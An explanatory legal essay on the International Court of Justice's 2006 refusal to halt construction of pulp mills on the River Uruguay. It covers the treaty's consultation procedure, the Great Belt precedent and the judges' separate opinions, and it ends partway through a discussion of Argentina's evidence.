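# The International Court of Justice's Refusal to Halt Pulp Mill Construction in Argentina v. Uruguay

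## The dispute, the river treaty and the power to order a halt

On 4 May 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice (the Court), the United Nations court in The Hague that decides legal disputes between states, to make Uruguay halt construction of two pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of the river the two countries share. Argentina wanted construction to stop until the Court had decided whether Uruguay could lawfully allow the mills. Ten weeks later, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), the Court refused by 14 votes to 1. It saw no evidence of imminent irreparable harm, and said that Uruguay, by continuing construction, took the risk of losing the case later.

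In November 2006 Uruguay made its own request, asking the Court to order an end to Argentine protesters' blockades of bridges between the two countries. The Court refused on 23 January 2007, again by 14 to 1 (International Court of Justice, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, 2007). The 2007 order concerned the bridges, though people often mistake it for another refusal to stop the mills. The two orders are easy to confuse because both end by finding, in the same words, that the circumstances "are not such as to require the exercise" of the Court's power. Bekker (2007) compared the two refusals three weeks after the second, in *Double Interim Relief Denial in Argentina-Uruguay Pulp Mill Dispute*. No Argentine or Uruguayan sat on the Court, so each government chose a judge ad hoc, a judge for this one case. In each order, the only dissenter was the judge chosen by the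 government whose request was refused.

### Two mills near Fray Bentos

A pulp mill turns wood chips into cellulose fibre for paper. Growers had turned part of Uruguay's grassland into eucalyptus plantations, and *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) gives this wood supply as the chief reason for building the mills there. Both sites were near the city of Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú.

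The first mill, CMB, belonged to the Spanish company ENCE, which formed Celulosas de M'Bopicuá to build it. The second, Orion, belonged to the Finnish company Botnia and lay a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay's environment ministry granted CMB its initial environmental authorization on 9 October 2003 and Botnia the same authorization on 14 February 2005, according to the International Court of Justice's final judgment in the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). At the hearings of June 2006, both governments expected Orion to start up in August 2007 and CMB in June 2008.

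In practice, Argentina's request was about Orion, because by then it was the only mill under construction. Uruguay's president had asked both companies in March to suspend construction. Botnia stopped for ten days. ENCE, which had done only groundworks, stopped for 90 days and never resumed, and on 21 September 2006 it announced that it would not build on the riverside site. Payne attributes the withdrawal to public pressure but dates it to 2005, a year earlier than the Court does.

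The two projects totalled $1.7 billion, the largest investment in Uruguay's history. Payne reports that $175 million came from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for financing private business. Uruguay told the Court that the working mills would add 2 per cent to its gross domestic product. People on the Argentine bank expected no such gain and feared for their farms and tourist trade. Residents on both sides worried about dioxins and other pollutants reaching fish, birds, honeybees and fruit crops. Argentina told the Court that the mills would affect areas that accounted for 90 per cent of fish production in the shared stretch of river, more than 4,500 tonnes a year.

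### What the river treaty required

The two countries had a treaty for this kind of project, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which they signed on 26 February 1975 (the 1975 Statute). The Court's founding rules are also called a Statute, and Article 41 of each matters in this case.

The 1975 Statute created a joint river commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. The commission is based in the Uruguayan city of Paysandú and has a permanent secretariat and an equal number of delegates from each state. It makes rules on matters such as navigation, the conservation of living resources and pollution. Each delegation has one vote, so CARU can make decisions only when both agree.

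Articles 7 to 12 lay down what a state must do before it carries out works large enough to affect navigation, the régime of the river (roughly, its pattern of flow) or the quality of its water:

1. The planning state informs CARU. CARU has 30 days to judge, on a first look, whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state.
2. If CARU thinks that it might, or cannot reach a decision, the planning state notifies the other state through CARU and supplies the technical data needed to assess the probable impact.
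3. The other state has 180 days to respond, counted from the day its delegation receives the full documentation. CARU may extend the period for a complex plan. If the other state does not object or does not reply, the work may go ahead.
4. A state that objects must identify the harmful aspects of the plan, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two governments then have 180 days from that objection to reach agreement.
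5. If they fail, the dispute passes to the judicial stage. Under Article 60 either state may bring to the Court a dispute about the treaty that direct negotiations cannot settle.

With complete documents and no extension, the steps that precede referral to the Court take about 390 days. The English translation uses "notify" for both of the first two steps. The authentic Spanish text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the River Uruguay* (1975), uses *comunicar* for informing CARU and *notificar* for notifying the other state, and the Court distinguished the two in 2010. It also held that the planning state must inform CARU before granting an initial environmental authorization, when the plan is developed enough for a preliminary review but a full impact study may not yet exist.

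CARU has a narrower role than its central place in the treaty might suggest. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez* points out that it has no power to authorize or reject a project submitted under Article 7. One delegation can send a plan to the second step by withholding its vote, but it cannot block the plan there.

Argentina accused Uruguay of breaching both its procedural obligations to inform, notify and consult, and its substantive obligations to prevent pollution and protect the river. The substantive obligations are chiefly in Article 41 of the 1975 Statute.

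Neither mill went through the five steps in order. CARU asked Uruguay for the environmental impact study of the CMB mill in October 2002 and again in April 2003. It received a summary for public release in May 2003, found it inadequate and asked twice more before Uruguay authorized the mill that October. Uruguay argued that Argentina had received ample information by other channels, and that the two foreign ministers had agreed on 2 March 2004 that CMB could go ahead, with CARU monitoring the water afterwards. Argentina replied that the ministers had agreed only that Uruguay would hand over information, and that this never arrived. A joint technical group met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006, and once both governments declared those talks a failure, the dispute could go to the Court. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations.

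The treaty has no provision on whether a builder may proceed while the Court considers a dispute, and much of the case depended on that question. Article 9 lets the builder proceed if the neighbour raises no objection, and Article 12 provides a route to the Court if a disagreement persists. Argentina argued for what it called a "no construction" obligation, under which Uruguay could not build until Argentina agreed or failed to object, or the Court ruled. Uruguay answered that this would amount to a veto over its industrial development, and that Argentina had never claimed such a right in the treaty's 31 years. The Court did not decide the question in 2006 and answered it only in the final judgment.

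### The power to order a halt

That judgment took almost four years. When Argentina filed its case, Orion was expected to start operating in fifteen months, so without an interim step the mill would be running long before the Court reached the merits, the stage at which it decides who is right.

The Court's power to take such a step comes from Article 41 of its Statute, which allows it to "indicate" provisional measures that "ought to be taken to preserve the respective rights of either party". Lawyers argued for decades over whether states had to obey, because *indicate* and *ought* do not clearly impose an obligation. Governments often treated the measures as optional, and *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) gives examples of disregarded orders from 1951 to 1993.

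The LaGrand case settled whether the Court's provisional measures are binding. Germany brought it on behalf of two brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom US authorities had arrested without telling them of their right to German consular help. On 3 March 1999 the Court ordered the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to prevent Walter LaGrand's execution while the case was pending. The State Department forwarded the order to the governor of Arizona without comment, the Solicitor General told the US Supreme Court that such orders are not binding, and Arizona executed him. Two years later the International Court of Justice (2001) held that its provisional measures are binding and that the United States had failed to comply.

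The judges first compared the two equally authentic texts of Article 41. The English has "ought to be taken", while the French has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". When authentic texts differ, the rules of treaty interpretation call for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. The Statute exists so that the Court can settle disputes by binding decisions, and Article 41 exists to preserve the rights in dispute until it does. A measure that either side could ignore would defeat both purposes. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes had proposed that the Court might "order" measures, but the drafters chose a weaker verb because the Court had no means of enforcing its decisions. The judges replied that measures could be binding even if the Court could not enforce them.

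Under the Court's ruling in LaGrand, an order to halt construction would have been legally binding on Uruguay, even though it would have followed just two days of hearings and come before any finding that Uruguay had done wrong.

In 2006, a state seeking provisional measures had to satisfy the Court on three points. First, the treaty clause it relied on had to provide a prima facie (at first sight) basis for the Court's jurisdiction. Second, there had to be a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage to a disputed right that a final judgment could not put right. Third, the request had to be urgent, meaning that the prejudice was likely to occur before the final judgment. In 2009 the Court added a fourth condition, plausibility, which requires the right itself to be at least arguable.

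Jurisdiction was largely undisputed, since Uruguay accepted that Article 60 of the 1975 Statute covered the core of the case. It objected only to claims about matters such as tourism and property values, and the judges did not rule on that objection. The parties disagreed about the other two conditions. Irreparable prejudice concerns rights, and it can affect a right to be consulted as well as a right to clean water, so Argentina could argue that consultation would be worthless once the mills were built. But Article 41 of the Court's own Statute protects the rights of "either party", and Uruguay claimed a right to build the mills, which a suspension might destroy by driving investors away.

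The two governments disagreed about what urgency required. Argentina argued that it was enough that the mills would start operating before the Court could rule and that there was a reasonable risk of damage once they did. Uruguay argued that the harm itself had to be "sufficiently certain or immediate", and noted that Argentina could always make a new request if new facts appeared.

### The precautionary principle

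International environmental law uses the precautionary principle to address dangers that are not yet proven. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". According to *The Precautionary Principle*, a guide from the sustainable development research institute IISD, states widely recognize the Rio wording but have no uniform understanding of the principle.

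Taken literally, Principle 15 removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it leaves open how much evidence makes a fear into a threat, who must supply that evidence, and whether to stop a project or license it on strict conditions. Argentina later invoked precaution as one of the principles the Court should use to interpret the 1975 Statute. Precaution is hard to reconcile with the test for provisional measures, because a state that asks for a halt must persuade the judges of irreparable and urgent prejudice when there is least to measure.

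### Timeline, 2002 to 2010

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2002 | The promoters of the CMB mill submit an environmental impact study to Uruguay. |
| 9 October 2003 | Uruguay grants the CMB mill its initial environmental authorization. |
| 2 March 2004 | The foreign ministers reach an "understanding" whose content the two states later dispute. |
| 14 February 2005 | Uruguay grants the Orion mill its initial environmental authorization. |
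| 3 August 2005 to 30 January 2006 | The joint technical group meets twelve times without agreement. |
| 4 May 2006 | Argentina files its case and asks for a halt to construction. |
| 13 July 2006 | The Court refuses **Argentina's** request to stop the mills. |
| 21 September 2006 | ENCE abandons the CMB site. |
| 29 November 2006 | Uruguay asks for an order against the bridge blockades. |
| 23 January 2007 | The Court refuses **Uruguay's** request about the blockades. |
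| 9 November 2007 | The Orion mill starts up. |
| 14 September to 2 October 2009 | The Court hears the parties on the merits. |
| 20 April 2010 | The Court finds that Uruguay breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones. |

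## Why the Court refused to stop construction in 2006

Uruguay's defence rested mainly on the difference between building a mill and running one. At the hearings on 8 and 9 June 2006, its lawyers pointed out that Argentina's written application referred only to the risks of operating the mills. A mill under construction discharges no effluent, and Uruguay said that regular water tests since work began had found no pollution from the construction. By then Argentina had also complained about construction itself, which it said had stopped tourism investment and sharply reduced property sales on its side of the river. Uruguay replied that Argentina had offered no evidence of such losses, that the 1975 Statute did not cover them, and that stopping construction would not undo them.

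The mills were still more than a year from operating. Before either could open, Uruguay's environmental agency, DINAMA, had to issue several permits, and it could demand revisions if an impact study was inadequate. Uruguay told the Court that these checks and strict licence conditions guaranteed that the mills would not harm the river. It added that both mills would meet the European Union's 1999 recommendations, which all European pulp plants had to satisfy by 2007, and would pollute less than many mills already operating in Argentina.

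Argentina cited the Hatfield Report, an independent study for the International Finance Corporation published in April 2006, as evidence that many serious issues remained open. It also said that Uruguay had set emission limits for the CMB mill at more than 12 times the average for similar plants in Canada. Uruguay answered that the Hatfield Report had not criticized DINAMA's assessments.

Uruguay also argued that Argentina's legal claim had "no serious prospect of success". It said the 1975 Statute does not forbid all pollution and requires only appropriate measures to keep pollution below prohibited levels. Against the alleged duty to wait, Uruguay cited the rule that later practice between the parties can help to interpret a treaty. It argued that the foreign ministers' understanding of March 2004 was such practice, and that two states that thought the treaty gave each a veto would not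 have dealt with the CMB mill in that way.

Uruguay also said that a suspension would cause the companies and their shareholders such losses that both projects would probably collapse. It said construction alone would create thousands of jobs, and the working mills would have an economic impact of more than $350 million a year, the basis for its figure of 2 per cent of gross domestic product. If Uruguay was right about the collapse, an order meant to preserve the situation for a few years would have settled the dispute in Argentina's favour, whatever the judges later decided about the law. But Uruguay had the most reason to predict a collapse, and the Court made no finding on whether one was likely. ENCE's failure to resume work after its own suspension gives the prediction some support, although public pressure may also explain that.

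Uruguay's last point answered Argentina's fear that finished mills would be a fait accompli, settling the dispute in practice before the court could rule on it. The International Court of Justice recorded Uruguay's reply that it alone had to decide whether to go on building, and that by doing so it would assume the risk of having to dismantle the mills if it lost.

### Breaches that a judgment could still remedy

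The Court first considered Argentina's request to suspend the permits and the building work, and then its request for a set of milder measures on cooperation. On suspension, it began with Argentina's procedural rights.

The Court did not decide whether Uruguay had breached the treaty's procedural obligations. It considered only whether a breach, if Argentina later proved one, would be impossible to remedy by the time of the final judgment, and it was "not at present convinced" that it would be. Even if the treaty also imposed a "no construction" obligation, requiring Uruguay to wait for a ruling before building, the Court was not convinced that a judgment on the merits would come too late to remedy a breach.

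This method would appeal to judges who had heard two days of argument on a treaty with no express answer. By assuming for the moment that Argentina was right about the law, they could refuse to halt construction without interpreting the treaty. The double negative also put the burden on Argentina. The Court found only that Argentina had not persuaded it that a later remedy would fail, and did not decide whether one would work.

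The Court did not say at this point what the remedy might be. Consultation is most useful before construction begins, and an apology or compensation four years later does not restore the chance to argue for another site. The Court's reasoning is much stronger if a final judgment could require Uruguay to dismantle the mill and restart the procedure. The Court discussed that possibility a few paragraphs later, and its answer on procedural rights relies on it.

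### Evidence and timing

On the substantive rights, the Court first acknowledged Argentina's concern for the river. It repeated its earlier statements that the environment is "not an abstraction" and that international law obliges states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. It then considered the authorization, construction and operation of the mills in turn.

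The Court found nothing in the record to show that the decision to authorize the mills itself posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river or to people on the Argentine bank. It also found that Argentina had not shown that building the mills would cause irreparable damage to the environment, or that construction posed a present threat of irreparable economic and social damage. The Court added, as Uruguay had argued, that Argentina had not shown that suspending the work would reverse the economic losses Argentina blamed on it.

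Operation was the serious worry, and here the Court gave two answers that are easy to run together.

One reason was that Argentina had so far supplied no evidence to suggest that pollution from the mills, once operating, "would be of a character to cause irreparable damage" to the river. The Court also noted that CARU was responsible for regulating pollution and keeping it to a minimum.

The Court also said that the threat of pollution was not imminent "in any event", because even Orion, the first mill due to open, would not operate before August 2007.

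Either finding was enough for the Court to refuse. The finding on timing was temporary, because each month of construction brought the first discharge closer. The finding on evidence would stand until someone produced better evidence, even if a mill started up on schedule.

The Court's answer on timing is the weaker of the two. A start-up thirteen months away can easily meet the Court's own test of urgency if the judgment is even further away. On the day it refused to stop construction, the Court also set the timetable for written arguments. According to Bekker, Argentina's were due on 15 January 2007 and Uruguay's on 20 July 2007. Uruguay's deadline was only weeks before Orion was due to open, and the hearings on the merits would come later still. Orion was therefore almost certain to be running before the judgment, as Argentina had said, and the Court did not suggest otherwise.

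The point about timing has a better defence, though the Court did not spell it out. If the danger lay in operating the mills, the appropriate measure was an order against starting them, which nobody needed in July 2006. Halting construction then would have imposed the whole cost of delay more than a year before the first possible discharge, to prevent a harm that a narrower order could still prevent in the summer of 2007. This defence depends on Argentina being able to return to the Court in time.

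The Court refused mainly because Argentina had not given it evidence that the mills would cause irreparable damage, meaning damage that no later judgment could put right. It did not find that the mills were safe. The Hatfield Report does not appear in this part of the Court's reasoning. Even as Argentina described it, the report showed that important questions about the mills were still unanswered, which is some way short of evidence of irreparable damage. A real objection to this test is that a government may have little more than open questions to offer before a plant is built. But if open questions were enough for a binding halt, a neighbour could stop almost any large factory on a shared river, because impact studies of large factories nearly always leave some unanswered.

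### Who bears the risk

Although it refused to suspend construction, the Court said in paragraph 78 of its order that Uruguay, by going ahead with the mills, "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits" that might follow. Construction at the site would not create a fait accompli, because the Court might later find that the works "must not be continued or must be modified or dismantled".

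Commentators usually shorten this to say that Uruguay could build at its own risk, a phrase the Court did not use. Bekker, for example, wrote that Uruguay would be "proceeding at its own risk". This wording is a little too broad. The Court was referring to the risk of losing the case. If Uruguay lost, it could not rely on the money already spent or the mill already built. The Court did not say that Uruguay would bear the risk of pollution. People on both banks and fish in the river would suffer any damage from the mills first, and Uruguay's legal responsibility would follow.

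The passage supports refusing a halt because it preserves Argentina's remedy, at least formally, which fits the earlier finding that a judgment could still repair any breach. It also gives a government that may have to pull down a mill a reason to think hard before finishing it. Uruguay had little ground to complain, because it had offered at the hearings to take that risk. The threat may not have been believable, however, since Bekker noted that the Court had never ordered a state to dismantle an industrial project. What became of the risk in this case is a question for the final judgment.

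The Court then turned to Argentina's milder requests, which were that it order Uruguay to cooperate in good faith, to take no further unilateral steps on the mills in breach of the 1975 Statute, and to do nothing else that might aggravate the dispute. The judges called the Statute's rules on cooperation "comprehensive and progressive" and stressed that both governments had to follow its consultation procedures in good faith, with CARU as the forum. They also stressed the need to protect shared resources while leaving room for sustainable development. However, Uruguay's representative had repeated at the close of the hearings that his country intended to comply fully with the Statute, and had again offered to monitor the river jointly with Argentina. The Court took note of these commitments and saw no grounds for ordering the measures.

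Uruguay's promise to comply with the treaty may have added little, because Uruguay believed that it was already complying. The two governments disagreed about what the treaty required, and the promise did not resolve that disagreement. The offer of joint monitoring was more definite, since monitoring could produce the data that Argentina lacked.

Finally, the Court stated that Argentina could make a fresh request "based on new facts". Article 75 of its Rules gives every unsuccessful applicant this right, and Uruguay had cited it as a reason to refuse the first request. Bekker explains that the Court applies the same conditions to a fresh request as to the original, provided that the new one is not an exact copy. He adds that, as of early 2007, the Court had never had to rule on a second request from a state whose first it had rejected.

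Argentina's ability to make a new request based on new facts is the most important safeguard in the case for the refusal, because it meant the Court had ruled only on the evidence then available. Poor monitoring results or a damaging new study would clearly have been new facts. The approaching start date would less clearly have qualified, since everybody knew the date in 2006. If Argentina had returned in July 2007 with the same evidence, the Court might have refused again on the ground that only the time left before the mill started had changed.

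### The Great Belt bridge

The Court quoted the sentence about works that must be "modified or dismantled" from its own 1991 order in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)*, a dispute over a bridge.

The Great Belt is a strait between the Danish islands of Zealand and Funen, and one of the few ways out of the Baltic Sea. Denmark planned a fixed road and rail link across it, including a suspension bridge with 65 metres of clearance over the main shipping channel on the eastern side. Finnish yards had been building drill ships and oil rigs since 1972, and most had left the Baltic through the strait. Some were far too tall for the bridge. The Finnish builder Rauma-Repola supplied offshore rigs to the Soviet Union, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Planned Danish Bridge Irks Finn Rigbuilder* (1991) cited a Moscow newspaper's report that its semisubmersible rigs could not clear the bridge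 with their derricks upright, even when partly submerged.

The other routes were poor substitutes for the Great Belt. Lower bridges already crossed the Little Belt and the Kiel Canal. The Sound, between Denmark and Sweden, had no bridge, but Finland said it was less than 8 metres deep, compared with 17 metres in the Great Belt.

Finland sued Denmark on 17 May 1991 and six days later asked the Court to stop any work on the eastern bridge that would impede the passage of ships, including drill ships and rigs. Denmark agreed that merchant ships of all countries could pass freely through its straits, but denied that this right extended to structures up to 170 metres high, which in its view were not ships. It said that most of the rigs could use the Sound, and that the rest could pass under the bridge if the builder waited to attach part of the derrick until afterwards. Denmark also asked that,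 if the Court did order a halt, Finland undertake to compensate it for its losses if Finland lost the case. The Court refused the halt and so never ruled on this request.

The Court refused Finland's request but accepted some of its legal arguments. It would not assume that Denmark could interfere with the passage Finland claimed just because rigs could take other routes or be taken apart. It also said provisional measures might be justified if Denmark were expected to obstruct the channel before the judgment.

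The timing of construction was decisive. Denmark stated, and Finland did not contest, that nothing would physically obstruct the strait before the end of 1994, when work on the bridge's cables was due to begin. The judges recorded this assurance and expected to finish the case before then, so Finland had not shown that construction would infringe its right while the case was pending.

Finland also claimed that it was already losing money because customers would not order rigs that might be trapped in the Baltic. The Court found that Finland had produced no invitation to tender for a rig that would need to leave the Baltic after 1994, and had not shown that the bridge was causing its yards' orders to fall.

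Finland's most interesting argument was that each finished part of the link would make the rest harder to change, because the parts depended on one another. Bids for the eastern bridge were due to expire on 18 August 1991. Once Denmark had awarded that contract, it would become harder and harder to accommodate tall rigs, long before any cable crossed the channel. Denmark came close to confirming this fear when it argued that, even if Finland won, the Court could award only money because undoing the work would be excessively burdensome.

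The Court's sentence about dismantling was its reply to Denmark. The Court would not decide on remedies in advance, but it did not rule out an order to stop, alter or take down works that infringed a legal right. It added a principle from its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, that a state cannot improve its legal position by anything it does while a case is pending. Denmark knew what Finland was claiming and had to decide for itself whether to delay or change the bridge, while Finland had to decide whether to look for other ways of getting its rigs out in case it lost. On 29 July 1991 the judges unanimously refused to halt construction, promised to decide the merits as quickly as possible, and said they would welcome negotiations.

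On 3 September 1992 Finland told the Court that the negotiations had produced a settlement, and the Court's president closed the case by order a week later in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1992). Denmark agreed to pay 90 million Danish kroner in compensation. The bridge opened to traffic in June 1998 with the 65 metres of clearance that Denmark had planned.

This precedent solidly supports the 2006 refusal in showing that the Court was applying an established rule when it told Uruguay that building would not strengthen its case. The rule had done no visible harm to Finland, which obtained a settlement while the work went on. The precedent gives less support for relying on a possible dismantling order to protect the objecting state. In 1991 the Court expected to give judgment before the bridge could block a single rig, so Finland did not have to rely mainly on such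 an order. Orion, however, would be running before the judgment, so Argentina had to rely on possible dismantling for much of the protection that Denmark's assurance had given Finland. That possibility was also untested, because the earlier case settled before judgment.

Uruguay accepted that it might have to demolish the mills, which helped the Court more than Denmark's earlier argument that demolition could not be a remedy.

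### What a binding halt does to the other side

Three judges in the majority wanted different or fuller reasons. Judge Bennouna thought the Court should have considered whether Argentina's claimed right appeared to exist. His complaint, like Judge ad hoc Vinuesa's dissent, supports the case for stopping construction. Judges Abraham and Ranjeva were concerned with what it means to order a sovereign state to do something before anyone has proved that the state did anything wrong.

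*Separate Opinion of Judge Abraham* argues that the Court cannot consider provisional measures without regard to the strength of the legal claim, because it always faces two sets of rights. Many writers held that the Court should assume the applicant's rights exist and ask only whether they are in danger. Abraham called this separation illusory. The state that opposes the request has at least the right of every sovereign to act as it chooses within international law, and an order to stop building restricts that freedom. He found it "unthinkable" that the Court should impose such an order without some reason to believe that the building is, or would be, unlawful.

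He tied the point to LaGrand. So long as a state could weigh the Court's advice against its own interests and carry on, there was little harm in giving the advice freely. Binding measures changed that. As Abraham put it, "the Court does not suggest: it orders". From this he drew three conditions for an order that a state act or refrain from acting:

1. There is a plausible case that the claimed right exists.
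2. One can reasonably argue that the other state's conduct is injuring the right, or is liable to injure it imminently.
3. The circumstances are urgent enough to justify a measure that protects the right from irreparable harm.

All three conditions must hold, so the Court may stop its analysis as soon as one fails. He did not insist on a precise standard for the first. The standard could be strict, requiring a certain degree of probability that the right exists, or lenient, requiring only that the right not be patently non-existent. He thought the strict standard was perhaps unnecessary, so long as the arguments were serious. The plausibility condition of 2009 is a requirement of this kind.

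None of this changed Abraham's vote, because Argentina had failed on the third condition and he fully agreed that the Court did not need to rule on the other two. He also explained why a halt needs justifying. It burdens a state that may turn out to have done nothing wrong, so it is not a neutral way to keep things as they are until the judges decide. This argument is somewhat weaker when the state has already given up part of its freedom by treaty, as Uruguay had on this river, though the two governments disagreed mainly about how much it had given up.

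In *Declaration of Judge Ranjeva*, Ranjeva (2006) agreed with the refusal but was not entirely satisfied with the Court's reasoning. The order focused on gaps in Argentina's evidence. He wrote that this criticism might be justified on the facts, but it did not address the risk that a binding interim order could become a provisional judgment, giving the applicant what it is suing for and prejudicing the judges' later examination of the merits. He thought that looking at a measure's effects was not enough to prevent this. He wanted the Court to compare the purpose of the measures with that of the main claim at the outset, and to dismiss any request that really sought a provisional judgment.

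Ranjeva did not say whether Argentina's request would have failed such a comparison, but Uruguay had argued something very similar. An order to stop building until the judgment would have enforced the "no construction" obligation throughout the proceedings, before the judges had decided whether it existed. Uruguay told the Court that it could not make such an order without prejudging the merits.

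But the same comparison can be made for Uruguay, which claimed a right to build pending the judgment. Refusing the order let it do so for that period. No neutral order was available on this point, because one government would enjoy the right it claimed for as long as the case lasted and the other would not. Ranjeva's test guards against this problem only when the Court gives an order.

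## The case for stopping construction

Argentina gave the Court two reasons to halt construction, and they require different kinds of proof. The first was that Uruguay had agreed by treaty to consult before building, and a finished mill would leave little to consult about. Argentina could make this argument without showing that the mills were harmful. The second was that nobody had yet established what the mills would do to the river, and Argentina did not think it should have to wait for damage to prove it. This argument would apply even if Uruguay had followed every step of the treaty. Judge Bennouna concentrated on the treaty right. Judge ad hoc Vinuesa defended both arguments, but his most distinctive claim concerns uncertainty.

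### A right that exists only before building

At the first day's hearing, Argentina's agent, Susana Ruiz Cerutti, summed up the treaty's method as "notify before destroying" (International Court of Justice, *CR 2006/46*, 2006). Argentina drew the "no construction" obligation from Article 9 of the 1975 Statute, which allows a state to build if its neighbour does not object. Argentina inferred that the state may not build if the neighbour does object.

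Marcelo Kohen, one of Argentina's lawyers, supported this reading with Article 12, which sends an unresolved disagreement to the International Court of Justice. He argued that the article has the judges decide whether a disputed project may go ahead, as well as interpret the treaty, and said he knew of no other treaty that gave them this role. If the builder could finish while they deliberated, they would have nothing left to decide. Argentina added that its right to the procedure would become "purely theoretical" once the mills stood, according to the Court's order, and that tearing them down later would not restore that right.

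These arguments did not require proof of pollution. On the second day Philippe Sands, also for Argentina, told the judges that Argentina could not yet form a final view of the mills because Uruguay had supplied too little information. In the French translation of his speech, the International Court of Justice's *CR 2006/48* (2006), he said Argentina had to show only that the projects could reasonably fall under Article 7, which starts the procedure.

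Uruguay had argued that it had no duty to notify anyone because its assessments found no harmful effects. Sands replied that Article 7 applies to works large enough to "affect" the quality of the water, and that Uruguay had replaced this word with a stricter test of significant damage. Sands's argument was stronger, because if a state could skip notification whenever its own studies found no harm, it alone would decide whether its neighbour heard of the project, although the treaty gives the initial review to CARU. Uruguay's own regulator, DINAMA, had also classified both mills as presenting a risk of major negative environmental impact.

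Kohen also argued that a halt was practical. Botnia had completed only about 12 per cent of the work on Orion, so the companies could still move the mills, and stopping early would reduce Uruguay's losses if the court ruled against it. He thought a halt more reasonable than banning the start-up of a finished mill or ordering its dismantling after judgment. He also took the Uruguayan president's request for a pause in March as an admission that a halt was reasonable. The request is weaker evidence than Kohen claimed, because a government can ask for a short voluntary pause to help negotiations without accepting that a court should impose one lasting years.

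The treaty argument has a harder problem, which is that Uruguay had already authorized both mills by May 2006, and no halt could make Uruguay's notification come before those decisions. Vinuesa, who wanted a halt, accepted that the Court cannot use provisional measures to repair an earlier breach without prejudging the merits. A halt could preserve only Argentina's remaining chance to influence the site and the design.

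That chance still had some value. Two Canadian experts noted in Hatfield Consultants' *Cumulative Impact Study* (2006), known as the Hatfield Report, that neither mill's plans included recovering and burning about half the effluent from its bleach plant. This proven technique would have cut most of the individual pollutants reaching the river by 25 to 50 per cent. Argentina could have pressed for such a change much more easily before Botnia installed the equipment.

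### The step missing from the Court's reasoning

The Court's president, Rosalyn Higgins, opened the hearings by telling both governments that the judges did not yet need to be persuaded that Argentina had the rights it claimed. They needed to know only whether those rights, if later proved, required urgent protection. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bennouna* accepts that this approach works in many cases. In the Great Belt case, Denmark agreed that Finland had a right of passage and disputed only its extent. In 1979, when the United States sued Iran over the hostages at the American embassy in Tehran, the judges could more easily presume that the American rights existed because Iran did not appear in court to contest them.

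Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about whether the right existed, and both had asked the Court for a provisional view. Uruguay's lawyer Luigi Condorelli told the judges that everything ultimately depended on whether the 1975 Statute gave each state a veto. He said they could not order a suspension unless they accepted, at least at first sight, that it did. The Court avoided the question by finding that a later judgment could remedy any breach.

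Bennouna thought this "begs the question". A court can still enforce a right to clean water after a period of unlawful building, but a right to have nothing built before the court rules can be honoured only before the ruling. If Uruguay could finish the mills while the case was pending, he wrote, such a right "would have simply ceased to exist", and he could not see what redress would revive it. He drew on a 2006 commentary on the Court's Statute by the legal scholar Karin Oellers-Frahm, who wrote that provisional measures must preserve a right's subject-matter, without which nobody can use the right.

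The Court could answer that ordering the mills dismantled and the procedure restarted would put Argentina back where it began. Bennouna agreed that the mills were not a fait accompli. But he asked what short- and medium-term effects such massive plants would have on an area that Argentina intended for tourism, and the Court did not answer this question in its order.

He still voted for the refusal. He thought that if the Court had provisionally found that Uruguay needed Argentina's consent, the right would have required urgent protection, and Uruguay would have had to withdraw the permits and freeze the site. But he found the treaty too unclear for even a provisional finding, and the material before the Court insufficient to resolve the doubt. The question therefore had to wait for the merits, and the Court had no basis for ordering a halt without an answer to it.

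Bennouna's reason for refusing is more candid than the Court's, since it allows that Argentina might lose something for good. It also sets a high standard for showing that the right exists. Judge Abraham would have accepted serious arguments for the right, and both sides can have serious arguments when a treaty is unclear. Argentina's reading might well have met the plausibility condition that the Court adopted in 2009, and the judges would then have had to decide whether the loss was irreparable. However, the Court held in 2010 that the treaty forbids building during the negotiations but not while a case is pending. A halt until judgment would therefore have enforced a duty that Uruguay did not have, which gives Bennouna's caution some support.

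### What Argentina's evidence showed

Romina Picolotti presented the environmental case on the first day. She said that nearly 300,000 people lived in the area of direct impact, and that the effluent would contain dioxins and furans, toxic compounds that persist and accumulate in living things. She also said the mills would discharge 1,500 million cubic metres of polluted water over 40 years. Sands added that the current was sometimes slow and that a wetland on the international Ramsar list lay 7 kilometres from Orion. These were good reasons to study the site carefully, but damage depends largely on how concentrated each pollutant is when it reaches fish or people, and the total volume of water is a poor measure of that concentration.

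Sands's most striking figures were for dioxins and furans. Uruguay's permit for the CMB mill allowed 200 milligrams a year, adjusted for toxicity, while he said that Canadian mills with the same output released only 16.4. Argentina used these figures to claim that Uruguay had set its limit more than 12 times too high. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 200 milligrams was a legal ceiling, and a mill can run well below its ceiling. Sands called the 16.4 a limit too, but he took it from a study of emission factors, which engineers use to estimate what mills actually release. The permit was also for CMB, where work had stopped.

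Sands was more effective when he criticized the companies' studies. The environmental assessment for CMB contained four paragraphs on fish. Sands said ENCE had copied them from a popular CARU booklet and had left out the third most numerous group of fish in the river.

Argentina's main document was the Hatfield Report. In mid-2005, after Uruguay had authorized both mills, the International Finance Corporation (IFC) asked for a study of their combined effects. It then hired Wayne Dwernychuk and Neil McCubbin, through Hatfield Consultants, to review the draft study and the comments on it. They signed their report on 27 March 2006, and the IFC (2006) released it on 11 April, about three weeks before Argentina went to court.

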